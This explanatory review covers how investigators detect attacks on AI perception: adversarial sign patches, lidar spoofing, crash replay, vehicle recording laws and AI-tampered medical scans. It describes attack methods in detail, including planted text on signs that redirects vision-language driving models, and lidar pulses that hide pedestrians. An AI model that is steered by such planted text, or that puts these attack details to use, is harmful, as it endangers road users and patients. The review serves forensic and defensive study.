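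To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single correct reading is enough to defeat it. To make the car register a fake sign, an attack needs to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack works in stretch *i* with probability *fᵢ*. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

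*P*(hide) = *f*₁·*f*₂·…·*fₘ*,

*P*(fake) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)·(1 − *f*₂)·…·(1 − *fₘ*).

An attack with a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches would hide a real sign in 3% of approaches and create a fake one in 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, which had an average success rate of 56.8% against the model they were designed for, and got a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach. The real difference is probably smaller, since light or an angle that helps an attack in one stretch is likely to help it in the next.

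Memory also can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

Later results fit the prediction that fake signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, produced pictures that look like street art or advertising but that sign-recognition software classifies as signs. Two commercial cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. Of 121 people shown such pictures, only 21% thought they were looking at a real sign.

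Because of this memory, the frames an investigator needs may come from well before the car acted. If a car brakes for a sign it registered a minute earlier, a recording of the last few seconds may not show the cause.

### Evidence on the road and in the video

Unlike a perturbation, a patch has to work after printing, from a distance and in changing light. It is therefore coarse enough to see and should survive video compression. It also appears in many frames. A car at 30 mph covers 50 metres in almost four seconds, and a camera recording 20 frames a second captures about 75 in that time. The investigator can use these frames to find the distance at which the car's reading changed.

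The patch may also still be there after a crash, in which case the investigator can photograph it closely and keep it as evidence, whereas a perturbation has to be estimated from a recording. If the attacker carries the patch away, though, the video may be the only evidence. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patches carried by walking pedestrians, including one disguised as a red camellia that was meant to make a car detect a stop sign.

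Graffiti on road signs is common, and Eykholt and colleagues imitated it for that reason, so marks on a sign do not prove an attack. An investigator could test suspect marks by putting random marks of the same size on an identical sign. If the random marks mislead the model about as often, the model is fragile and there is little reason to suspect an attacker. If only the suspect marks mislead it, and do so from many distances and angles, someone probably designed them.

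It is unclear whether anyone has maliciously used a patch against cars in ordinary traffic. The attacks described above were all experiments. Real attacks would be easy to miss, since a car's failure to stop at a defaced sign may look like vandalism combined with a software error.

### Locating the patch

Diagnosing a suspect frame usually starts with finding the region that misled the model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences, mainly against patches that hide people from detection software. One, SAC, uses a network trained on examples of patches to mark suspicious pixels. Another, NutNet, uses a generative model of ordinary images and marks whatever does not fit. Others look for general properties of patches, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

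Zheng and colleagues used average precision, a score out of 100 that also takes false detections into account, to measure how well software found people in the attacked images. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7. SAC raised it to 60.9, taking 44 milliseconds per image, and NutNet raised it to 76.5, taking 71 milliseconds. A third tool, PAD, did almost as well as NutNet but needed about 30 seconds per image.

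The best tool for an investigator may differ from the one that helps a car most. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, restored slightly fewer detections than NutNet but outlined the patches much more accurately. On one common type of patch, the overlap between outline and patch was 77% for NAPGuard and 18% for NutNet (100% is a perfect match). On one type of natural-looking patch, however, NAPGuard's overlap fell to 11%. Those patches were also much weaker attacks, so disguising a patch seems to make it less effective.

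Road signs are even harder for these tools, probably because a genuine sign is itself a bold printed pattern. When Ma and colleagues tested three of the tools on their fake signs, NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the car's software detected only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the software detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. A good result on pedestrians is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on signs.

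Some tools also fail against patches designed to evade them. Zheng and colleagues found that such patches easily bypassed SAC, while PAD resisted them well because it relies on a large, complicated model that is hard to optimise against. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car but fast enough for analysis after a crash. Its findings would still need checking, since it tended to mistake people for patches in outdoor photographs.

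Training on a wider range of patches can help with unfamiliar ones, though not reliably. On one patch type absent from the training data, retraining raised the score from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with another tool, Adyolo.

### Covering the region and running the model again

Once investigators have located a suspect region, they can cover it and run the model again. If the reading changes, the region contributed to the original reading. In an early test in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019), covering the 0.4% of pixels that contributed most to the label changed the label in 98% of images with one kind of patch. Zheng and colleagues found that filling the region with plain black generally works. Black fill also suits an investigation because it adds no invented detail about what might have been behind the patch.

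Covering the digits on a genuine speed limit sign can change its reading, so a changed reading does not prove that the covered region was a patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines how serious this problem is for PatchCleanser, a defence that does not need to locate the patch beforehand.

PatchCleanser lays 36 overlapping masks over the image one at a time, so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a certain size. If the model gives the same label under every mask, the software accepts it. If one mask produces a different label, the software keeps that mask and adds each of the others in turn. If the new label stays the same, it is probably the true one, and the first mask's position shows roughly where the patch is. Single masks and pairs together give 36·37/2 = 666 masked versions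 of each image.

If the model labels all 666 masked versions of a clean image correctly, no patch of that size can change the final answer, whatever its position or appearance. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method. But with ordinary models, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8% of sign images. Masks over the centre hid the digits, and speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

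They then trained the model on masked signs, so that it learned to use whatever remained visible. This raised the certified share to 60.0%. On images with patches, the model with the defence was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary model. On clean images, however, accuracy was 93.7% instead of 99.2%.

The defence raises accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on patched signs and lowers it by 5.5 on clean ones. More than 38% of all signs would need patches before it improved accuracy overall (5.5/(9.1 + 5.5)). The patches in this test were fairly weak, and stronger ones would lower that threshold, but hardly to the share found in real traffic. The method therefore seems better suited to checking a reading that is already in doubt than to replacing the normal one. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches, not printed ones.

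If a sticker hides the digits completely, covering it leaves nothing to read. The correct limit then has to come from outside that image.

### Comparing models, frames, sensors and maps

A patch designed to fool one model may affect another differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on every frame. One draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. If the first finds *N*₁ objects, the second finds *N*₂, and *M* of them match in both place and label, the consistency score is

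*C* = 2*M* / (*N*₁ + *N*₂).

If the models find 10 and 8 objects and agree on 6, *C* is 0.67. For one pair of models, *C* averaged 0.91 on clean driving scenes and 0.10 when the researchers attacked the model that draws boxes. With the best pairs, an attacked image scored lower than a clean one in 99.9% of comparisons. This figure fell to about 95% when the attacker also tried to make the two models agree. The system processed 20 frames a second.

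These results are for perturbations spread over whole images. The only evidence on printed patterns comes from one road test with an altered stop sign. The box-drawing model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the outlining model found it. The system logged an alert but did not pass it to the software that drives the car.

The false alarm rate has to be very low. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% per frame would cause a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would help only partly, because successive frames look alike.

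Comparing frames can also reveal an attack directly, if an object's label changes or the object moves implausibly. *AD²* (2026) does this and also compares cameras whose views overlap. But a printed patch moves with the object it is attached to, and an attacker can design it to give steady readings. PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested it on an attack against software that follows a person by camera. PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of the attacks, a lower rate than the 5% of genuine cases it reportedly flags by mistake, so its alarms were not useful for detecting this attack.

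Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, can distinguish a solid sign from an image projected on a wall. It is little help in determining whether the sign originally read 30 or 80, and an attacker can deceive lidar too.

A map can supply a sign's meaning when the camera fails to read it. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car has reason to slow down. *MobilBye* (2019) proposed checking signs against a shared database of the kind a navigation app could build, but noted that this requires an internet connection and that false GPS signals could defeat it.

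Maps also contain errors. In a campus trial described in *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021), the camera correctly found two signs that were missing from the map. A mismatch may therefore mean only that the map is out of date, and maps will often lack temporary roadworks signs.

A map is even less useful for things that change. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports a trial in which a patch under a traffic light made a self-driving research car's software read red as green, even though the car used a detailed map. The map presumably didn't help because it can show where a light is but not its current colour.

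### Misleading text in the scene

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words. These models can read text anywhere in view and may treat it as information about the scene or even as an instruction. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a large collection of real photographs containing misleading text. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), this text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average.

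Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried to control what a vehicle does by showing it signs with short written instructions. They adjusted both the wording and the appearance of the signs. They succeeded in 81.8% of attempts in simulation against DriveLM, a research system for driving, and in at least 87% of attempts with a real robotic vehicle. In one example, the model ignored or obeyed a sign depending only on its colours.

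Planted text is easier to interpret than a patch, because an investigator can read what the attacker wanted. It may be harder to detect automatically, since streets are full of legitimate text and the planted letters can look ordinary. Covering the text and running the model again is still a good test. These systems produce written decisions before the vehicle moves, and investigators could use a log of them to find when the text began to influence the model. The log could be essential, because Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker might show the message on a removable display and delete it afterwards.

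### What a car can find out at 30 metres per second

A car moving at speed *v* travels a distance *d* = *v*·*t* while its software runs for time *t*. The table shows these distances at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). It includes *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence designed for small onboard computers, which took 0.326 seconds per image on a laptop and 1.384 seconds on an embedded board. The time for the 666 masked images assumes 5 milliseconds each. The measurements come from different computers and tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

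| Step | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two models | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Locating a patch with NutNet | 0.071 s | 2.1 m |
| PatchBlock on a laptop | 0.326 s | 9.8 m |
| PatchBlock on an embedded board | 1.384 s | 41.5 m |
| Running all 666 masked images | 3.3 s | 100 m |
| Locating a patch with PAD | about 30 s | about 900 m |

Suppose the camera first reads a sign from 50 metres away, which is generous for the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. The car reaches the sign 1.7 seconds later. PatchBlock on the embedded board would finish with 8.5 metres left, while PAD would finish when the car was almost a kilometre past the sign. Even with an instant answer, the car could not stop before the sign, because braking hard at 7 metres per second squared would take *v*²/(2·7), or about 64 metres.

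The car's software can decide whether to trust a reading and perhaps roughly locate the suspect region of the image. That may be enough to choose a safe response, which depends on the kind of error. If the camera reports a 5 km/h limit on a motorway and the map does not show it, the car should slow gently at most, because sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera cannot find, stopping unnecessarily is usually safer than missing a real sign.

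Identifying the method and the model behind a patch has to come later, but a patch recovered from the road could make this easier than it is with a perturbation. Investigators can print copies and test them on many public models. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, an older attack made the model it was designed for detect a fake stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but it worked in fewer than 5% of cases on most other models. A similar gap in tests of a recovered patch would point strongly to the model the attacker used.

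The newer attack by Ma and colleagues, like a perturbation that transfers well, would be much harder to trace to the model used to design it. It averaged 82.7% across eight models and did not work unusually well on that one. The distances and angles at which a patch works may not help identify the model either, because the printed patches in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) fooled different models from largely the same positions.

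## Spoofed sensors and the records a crash leaves

A printed patch may still be on the road after a crash, but a false laser signal ends when the attacker switches off the device. Witnesses are unlikely to have noticed it, because most lidars use infrared light, which people cannot see. An investigator who suspects sensor spoofing therefore depends mainly on what the car recorded.

### How false laser returns add or hide objects

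A lidar sends laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. An echo that arrives after a delay Δ*t* comes from an object at distance

*d* = *c*·Δ*t*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. One nanosecond more or less changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor records each echo as a point, and detection software looks for the shapes of cars and people in the resulting point cloud.

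A spoofing device sends its own pulses to the lidar. If the lidar registers one as an echo, it records a point where there may be nothing. To add an object, the attacker must time the pulses precisely enough for the points to form a plausible shape. The attacker can sometimes hide an object just by swamping the real echoes with false pulses, so that the points scatter at random and the software no longer finds a shape. This requires much less control over timing, which explains most of the results on newer sensors.

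### Results on newer lidars

Most early experiments used one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured attacks on nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). With improved equipment, they could place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, about three times as many as a nearby car normally produces. An attacker with such equipment can imitate a car without exploiting a weakness in the detection software.

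The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars in the injection tests on which the researchers could draw a shape of their choice. Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses or give their pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other, but the features also make spoofing harder. On one sensor the interval varied by 0.3 microseconds, enough to misplace a false point by up to 45 metres. That sensor still registered more than 19,000 false points, but they appeared as noise rather than in the shape of a car.

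Sato and colleagues then simulated these effects on several detection models. Random timing cut the rate at which injected cars fooled the models from at least 88% to 34% or less for most models. Fingerprinting protected the models much less. The sensor that used it accepted only 113 false points, but the models could recognise a car from very few points, and reducing the false car to 100 random points lowered the success rate by 3% on average.

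### Results at driving speed

Those measurements used stationary sensors. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a lidar on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian during attacks at 60 km/h and without an attack. The detection software also differed between the two sensors.

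| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprint, attacked | No fingerprint, normal | Fingerprint, attacked | Fingerprint, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

On the sensor without a fingerprint, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. On the sensor with a fingerprint, the attack worked well at long range but had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. The attack device often failed to detect the lidar pulses it needed to time this attack.

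After a crash, a pedestrian missed at 30 metres would be strong evidence that something unusual had happened to the first system, but almost no evidence that it had happened to the second. An investigator therefore needs to know how often a system fails when nobody is attacking it.

Adding a false object at 60 km/h worked on an older lidar with predictable pulses, which registered about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres. Random pulse timing would have prevented this attack. All the fast tests took place on a straight, flat private road with a person driving. The tests with self-driving software in control were much slower. At 5 km/h the vehicle hit an inflatable car it had not detected, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. False lidar data can therefore cause a collision, but the researchers acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

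### Traces in the sensor data

An attack that hides an object by flooding the lidar leaves a patch of random points, and Sato and colleagues think a car could detect this pattern fairly easily. An investigator could also look for it if the car stored the point cloud. A list of detected objects would show only that the car did not detect the hidden pedestrian.

Recognising the interference does not reveal which objects it hid. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. The paper therefore uses the full waveform, the strength of the light reaching the sensor over time, before the sensor reduces it to points. An investigator could use this much larger record only if the car had saved it.

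A false object leaves a different trace. On the VLP-16, timing errors shifted the whole false shape towards or away from the sensor by about 35 centimetres between frames. If the sensor produces ten frames a second, a stationary false car would appear to jump back and forth at around 3.5 metres per second, which a real parked car would not do. A more precise spoofing device could reduce the effect.

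Many vehicles also use lidar to estimate their position, by matching each scan to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false points can corrupt this estimate even in streets and buildings with many distinctive features. They detected the attack by comparing the estimate with data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not respond to laser light. Inertial data take up little space, so they are easy to keep as a second source for an investigator.

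None of these traces proves intent. Another car's lidar can produce false points, which is why manufacturers introduced random timing. An investigator would have to rule out such interference and test the sensor for defects before concluding that someone attacked it.

### Replaying a crash and changing one factor

An anomaly in the data may not have caused the crash. To test whether it did, an investigator can reconstruct the crash in a simulator, change one factor and run it again. If the crash no longer happens, that factor was necessary for it, at least in the simulation.

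*RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) presents a record-and-replay system for drones and other robotic vehicles. As the vehicle moves, a mathematical model predicts how it should respond to its motors. The system records little until a prediction is wrong, for example because of a gust of wind. It then records more often and stores the disturbance separately from the effect of the motors. This lets an investigator change a setting in the replay, which changes how the vehicle moves, and still apply the same gust to the vehicle in its new position.

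In one example, an attacker changes a single control setting on a delivery drone. The drone flies normally for days, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in strong wind. Many legitimate changes to other settings happen between the attack and the crash. Replaying the flight with one change removed at a time shows that the crash disappears only when the attacker's change is removed.

For spoofed sensors, RVPlayer starts from something the investigator can verify, usually the place where the vehicle crashed. It checks the satellite position against that place, then uses the sensors it has verified to check others. To find when the spoofing began, it uses the difference between two sensors. Suppose that from time *t*₀ a false satellite signal makes the measured position drift away at *r* metres per second. The difference from the position calculated with inertial sensors is

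*e*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) before *t*₀, and *e*(*t*) = *r*·(*t* − *t*₀) + *b*(*t*) afterwards,

where *b*(*t*) is the ordinary drift of the inertial sensors. The difference grows slowly in both periods, so the start is hard to see. But its rate of change jumps by *r* at *t*₀, which produces a spike in the second derivative. With *f* readings a second, the spike is about *r*·*f*. A drift of 0.5 metres per second and ten readings a second would give a spike of 5 metres per second squared, which stands out clearly from ordinary sensor errors.

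In an evaluation of 1,194 attacks, RVPlayer found the cause of every one that led to an accident. In a comparison, an existing method found 32 of 53 sensor-spoofing cases. RVPlayer also needed 93% less storage than simple logging. In the drone example, it used 0.17 gigabytes a day instead of about 4.

These results support the method less strongly for cars than the total suggests. Of the attacks, 1,146 were simulated on only five recordings of real drives, and all of these falsified the satellite position. Lidar served as the trusted reference, so if an attacker spoofs the lidar, the investigator needs another trusted sensor. Choi, Cheng and Zhang also assume that the attacker has not altered the log.

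The reported comparison had no false positives, but it included only ten accidents with natural causes. Even a method that wrongly attributed a quarter of such accidents to an attacker would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right (0.75¹⁰). A court or an insurer would want a test with many more of these accidents.

### Tracing a crash through self-driving software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adapts replay to cars whose software has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. It reconstructs the crash in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and nearby vehicles, then identifies the trigger by finding the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash. Comparing the messages between modules in the runs with and without the crash shows which module went wrong first. ROCAS then searches that module for a setting that can be changed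 to prevent the crash.

One simulated car stopped in the middle of a roundabout. When the researchers removed a red truck ahead of it, the car drove on. The truck looked slightly like a red traffic light, and the software estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, which was above its threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car continue with the truck still there, but raising the speed limit made no difference.

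The evaluation used 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. ROCAS identified a trigger for every type and a responsible setting for ten, which account for 137 of the accidents. In the other two types, the software lacked a necessary feature, so no setting was responsible. Comparing modules was essential because Baidu's Apollo system has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. The records took up about 30 megabytes per 30 seconds, or 3.6 gigabytes an hour.

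ROCAS was not designed to find spoofing, and its recordings make spoofing easy to overlook. It saves the positions of the vehicles that the car detected, but not the sensor signals behind those detections. If an attacker had created a false car, the replay would show an ordinary car in that place. Removing that car would prevent the crash, so the investigator would correctly identify it as the trigger but would not learn that it never existed. If the attacker had hidden a real car, the replay would not include it and might not reproduce the collision.

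Investigators may also find a software setting responsible for a crash that an attacker caused, since a more cautious threshold might have prevented it. This finding can therefore help improve the software, but it does not settle who was to blame.

ROCAS cannot find a faulty module in a car that uses one network for all of its driving. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies usually don't share real crash data.

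### The Cruise collision of October 2023

One unusually well-documented crash shows how much investigators can recover from a car's own data. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. The published findings attribute the robotaxi's behaviour to its software, not an attack.

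Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Carrier Management (2024) reports from Exponent's second-by-second account that the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and miscalculated its own position. As a result, it kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) adds that the robotaxi had classified the crash as a side collision.

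The software had also lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). It did not detect her while the robotaxi was dragging her, even though her legs were partly visible to one of the robotaxi's cameras.

Reconstructing a crash requires video and a moment-by-moment record of how the software interpreted its surroundings. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, describes a 45-second, nine-pane video that showed the impact and the dragging. The lawyers also reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Fortune notes that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out, so outsiders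 cannot check every step.

A what-if replay could test each of the three errors separately. For instance, an engineer could correct the software's estimate of the point of impact and nothing else. If the simulated car then stopped at once, that error was necessary for the dragging. If it still pulled over, one of the other errors was enough to cause the dragging.

Suppose someone had used a laser to hide the pedestrian from the lidar. The software's log might look much the same, with a pedestrian it had tracked and then lost. To tell an attack from a software failure, an investigator would need the lidar's point cloud and the original camera images, with accurate timestamps for both. If the points from her body were present and normal, the sensor had worked and the software had failed. If a patch of random points covered the place where the camera showed her legs, something had interfered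 with the lidar.

Investigators could also rerun the same software on the stored data. If it loses the pedestrian again, the cause lies in the data or the software's normal response to them, not in a temporary computer fault. If it loses her with the disturbed lidar data but tracks her when a simulated clean scan replaces them, the disturbance probably caused the failure. Investigators would still need the waveform, an inspection of the sensor or roadside evidence to tell a deliberate attack from accidental interference.

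In the Cruise case, the camera evidence suggests a fault in perception. A laser aimed at the lidar would not explain why the software also failed to recognise legs that a camera had recorded. The car's cameras and police evidence from the scene confirmed that the pedestrian and the first collision were real.

### What vehicles must record

Cruise's data were far richer than most laws require. The table sets out the main rules on recording and reporting.

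| Rule | What it covers | Raw sensor data | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | Speed, braking, airbags and similar readings from the last 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | No | Readable for at least 10 days after a crash test, with no general period for keeping the data |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and collisions | No | Depends on national law, with a suggested capacity of about six months' use |
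| Chinese standard GB 44497-2024 | Events, the state of the vehicle and system, and information about the surroundings | No full lidar record | Limited by the recorder's capacity |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode | Yes, but the law does not say how raw | Three years |
| US crash-reporting order | A written report to the federal road safety agency | No | Not applicable |

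An event data recorder is a small memory that stores readings from around the time of a crash. The US rule sets standards for these recorders but does not require manufacturers to install them. A December 2024 amendment extends the recorded period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the recording rate from two to ten readings a second. As issued, it gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. The European Union requires recorders in all new cars, under a UN regulation that, like the earlier US rule, covers 5 seconds before a crash.

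These readings could show that a car braked hard on an empty road, but not whether a false lidar object, a misread sign or a software error caused it to brake. Recording for longer helps little, because the recorder still stores no lidar or camera data.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The recorder it requires mainly helps establish whether the person or the system was driving. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it for a final vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road and report safety problems, but it appears to leave the storage of raw sensor data largely up to them.

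China's standard applies to new types of highly automated vehicle from January 2026. Its records cover the vehicle's surroundings, so they should give an investigator more information than the UN event log does. But a list of detected objects has the same weakness as the records in ROCAS, because a false car would be listed as if it were real.

California's law comes closest to what spoofing investigators need. It covers vehicles that a company has put into public service and requires that the data can't be overwritten. However, the required 30 seconds end at the collision, and the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian after hitting her. A recorder that kept only the legal minimum could have missed the dragging, which was the most important part. It could also miss the cause of a crash if the car was acting on a road sign it had detected more than 30 seconds earlier, since some cars store signs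 for longer than that.

Crash reports are useful mainly for learning that a crash happened. Under the federal order as amended in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious automated-vehicle crashes. The report describes the crash and lists the available data. The agency can then ask for more, but it depends on the company to describe the crash fully. Quinn Emanuel's report found that when Cruise first briefed regulators, it had not pointed out that its car dragged a pedestrian, although it had tried to show them the full video.

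### The duty to monitor attacks

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. In the European Union, this has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles for attacks, respond to any they find, and report the results to the authority at least once a year. They must also be able to provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. China has had a comparable standard for new vehicle types since January 2026.

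The regulation does not say which sensor data a manufacturer must keep or for how long, so the duty to support analysis may not ensure that spoofing can be diagnosed. The regulation's list of example threats includes false satellite-positioning messages. Aiming a laser at a lidar does not change any software or involve entering a network, so a manufacturer might monitor its computers closely and still have no record of the attack.

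Storage limits are a weak reason to keep no sensor data. If a lidar records a million points a second at 16 bytes each, thirty seconds of data would take about 480 megabytes and a full day would take 1.4 terabytes. A car could continuously overwrite a short recording and preserve it after a collision, a sudden stop or conflicting sensor readings. Saving the full waveform would take much more space, so a manufacturer might keep it only for the few seconds around such an event.

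## Medical scans with disease added or removed

Hospitals normally archive the images used to make a diagnosis, whereas many cars discard the sensor data recorded during a crash. Investigators examining a suspect scan therefore often have the complete image, but someone may have edited it before it reached the archive. Adding a tumour could lead to needless surgery, and removing one could leave a patient untreated.

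A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and uses them to calculate cross-sections, or slices, that together show the body in three dimensions. It sends the slices in a standard format, DICOM, to a central server, which stores them and passes them to the radiologist's workstation. The radiologist reports the findings, and the patient's doctor usually acts on the report. If someone alters the scan before it reaches the radiologist, both doctors will rely on a false image.

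### The CT-GAN experiment

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) was the first full demonstration of this attack. Its software replaced a small block of a lung scan with tissue that a generative model produced to match the surroundings. One version of the model, trained on cancerous tissue, added tumours, and another, trained on healthy tissue, removed them. The model worked on a cube of about 33,000 points, and a whole CT scan can contain over 157 million, so almost all of the scan stayed genuine. The software also added noise to hide the unnatural smoothness of the new tissue.

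Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that some were fake. The researchers had added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 untouched. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removed tumours. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so the tampering caused the errors. The radiologists thought a third of the fake tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise where a tumour had been, and the other two had noticed nothing.

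These readings give a 90% success rate for removal, lower than the published rates of 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. Many scans had contained several tumours, and a radiologist who found even one would still diagnose the patient correctly. Counting individual tumours instead of patients gives 95%.

The researchers also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. It detected cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans whose tumours had been removed. An attacker who only needs to fool such a model could use an invisible perturbation instead, but that would not change what a radiologist sees.

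The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for it in 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 70% of cases with added cancer and 87% to 90% of cases with removed cancer, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The warning was almost useless against removals, as the radiologists identified only 2 of 30 and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 other cases. They did better with added tumours, partly because one radiologist noticed a recurring pattern.

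Suspicion of tampering can also harm patients. In a further test, one of the radiologists looked for tumours that the researchers had simply copied from other scans and pasted in. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also mistook three of ten real cancers for fakes.

### Later tests with radiologists and AI models

Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own model, but anyone can now ask a general image generator for an X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of X-rays made with ChatGPT and with RoentGen, a specialised generator of chest X-rays. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used newer generators from OpenAI and Google. They made some X-rays from a written description alone and others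 by editing a healthy person's X-ray to show a disease.

Two smaller studies covered other kinds of scan. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* used bone scans, and *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* used MRI scans of pituitary tumours. The table shows how well readers in the four studies spotted fakes when they knew to look for them.

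| Images | Readers | Number of images | Result | Real images wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT X-rays (RSNA) | 17 | 264, including the RoentGen set | 75% of answers right | Not given |
| X-rays from text (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 640 fake, 320 real | 56% of fakes caught | 7.6% |
| Edited X-rays (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 640 fake, same 320 real | 34% of fakes caught | 7.6% |
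| Bone scans | 4 | 400 | 48% of answers right | Not given |
| Pituitary MRI | 2 | 75 fake, 75 real | 19% of fakes caught | 17% |

The bone scan and MRI readers did barely better than chance. Only the RSNA study also tested radiologists who did not know about the fakes. They first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT X-rays. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images. Once the radiologists were warned, their accuracy ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though bone and joint specialists did better than the others.

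General AI models were no more reliable. Four of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT X-rays and 52% to 89% on the RoentGen ones. GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT images, detected more of them than the Google and Meta models did, but not all.

Fake X-rays often look "too perfect", with very smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures, according to the study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also lists uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue, and notes that updates to the generator may remove such flaws. Edited X-rays have fewer of these flaws because they keep much of a real person's anatomy and the original image's texture. This probably explains why the radiologists caught far fewer edited X-rays than wholly synthetic ones.

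Radiologists were much better at spotting fakes when they could compare them with real images. Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed them again, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for one generator and 84% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. A clinic has no such pair, but an earlier X-ray of the same patient might serve a similar purpose.

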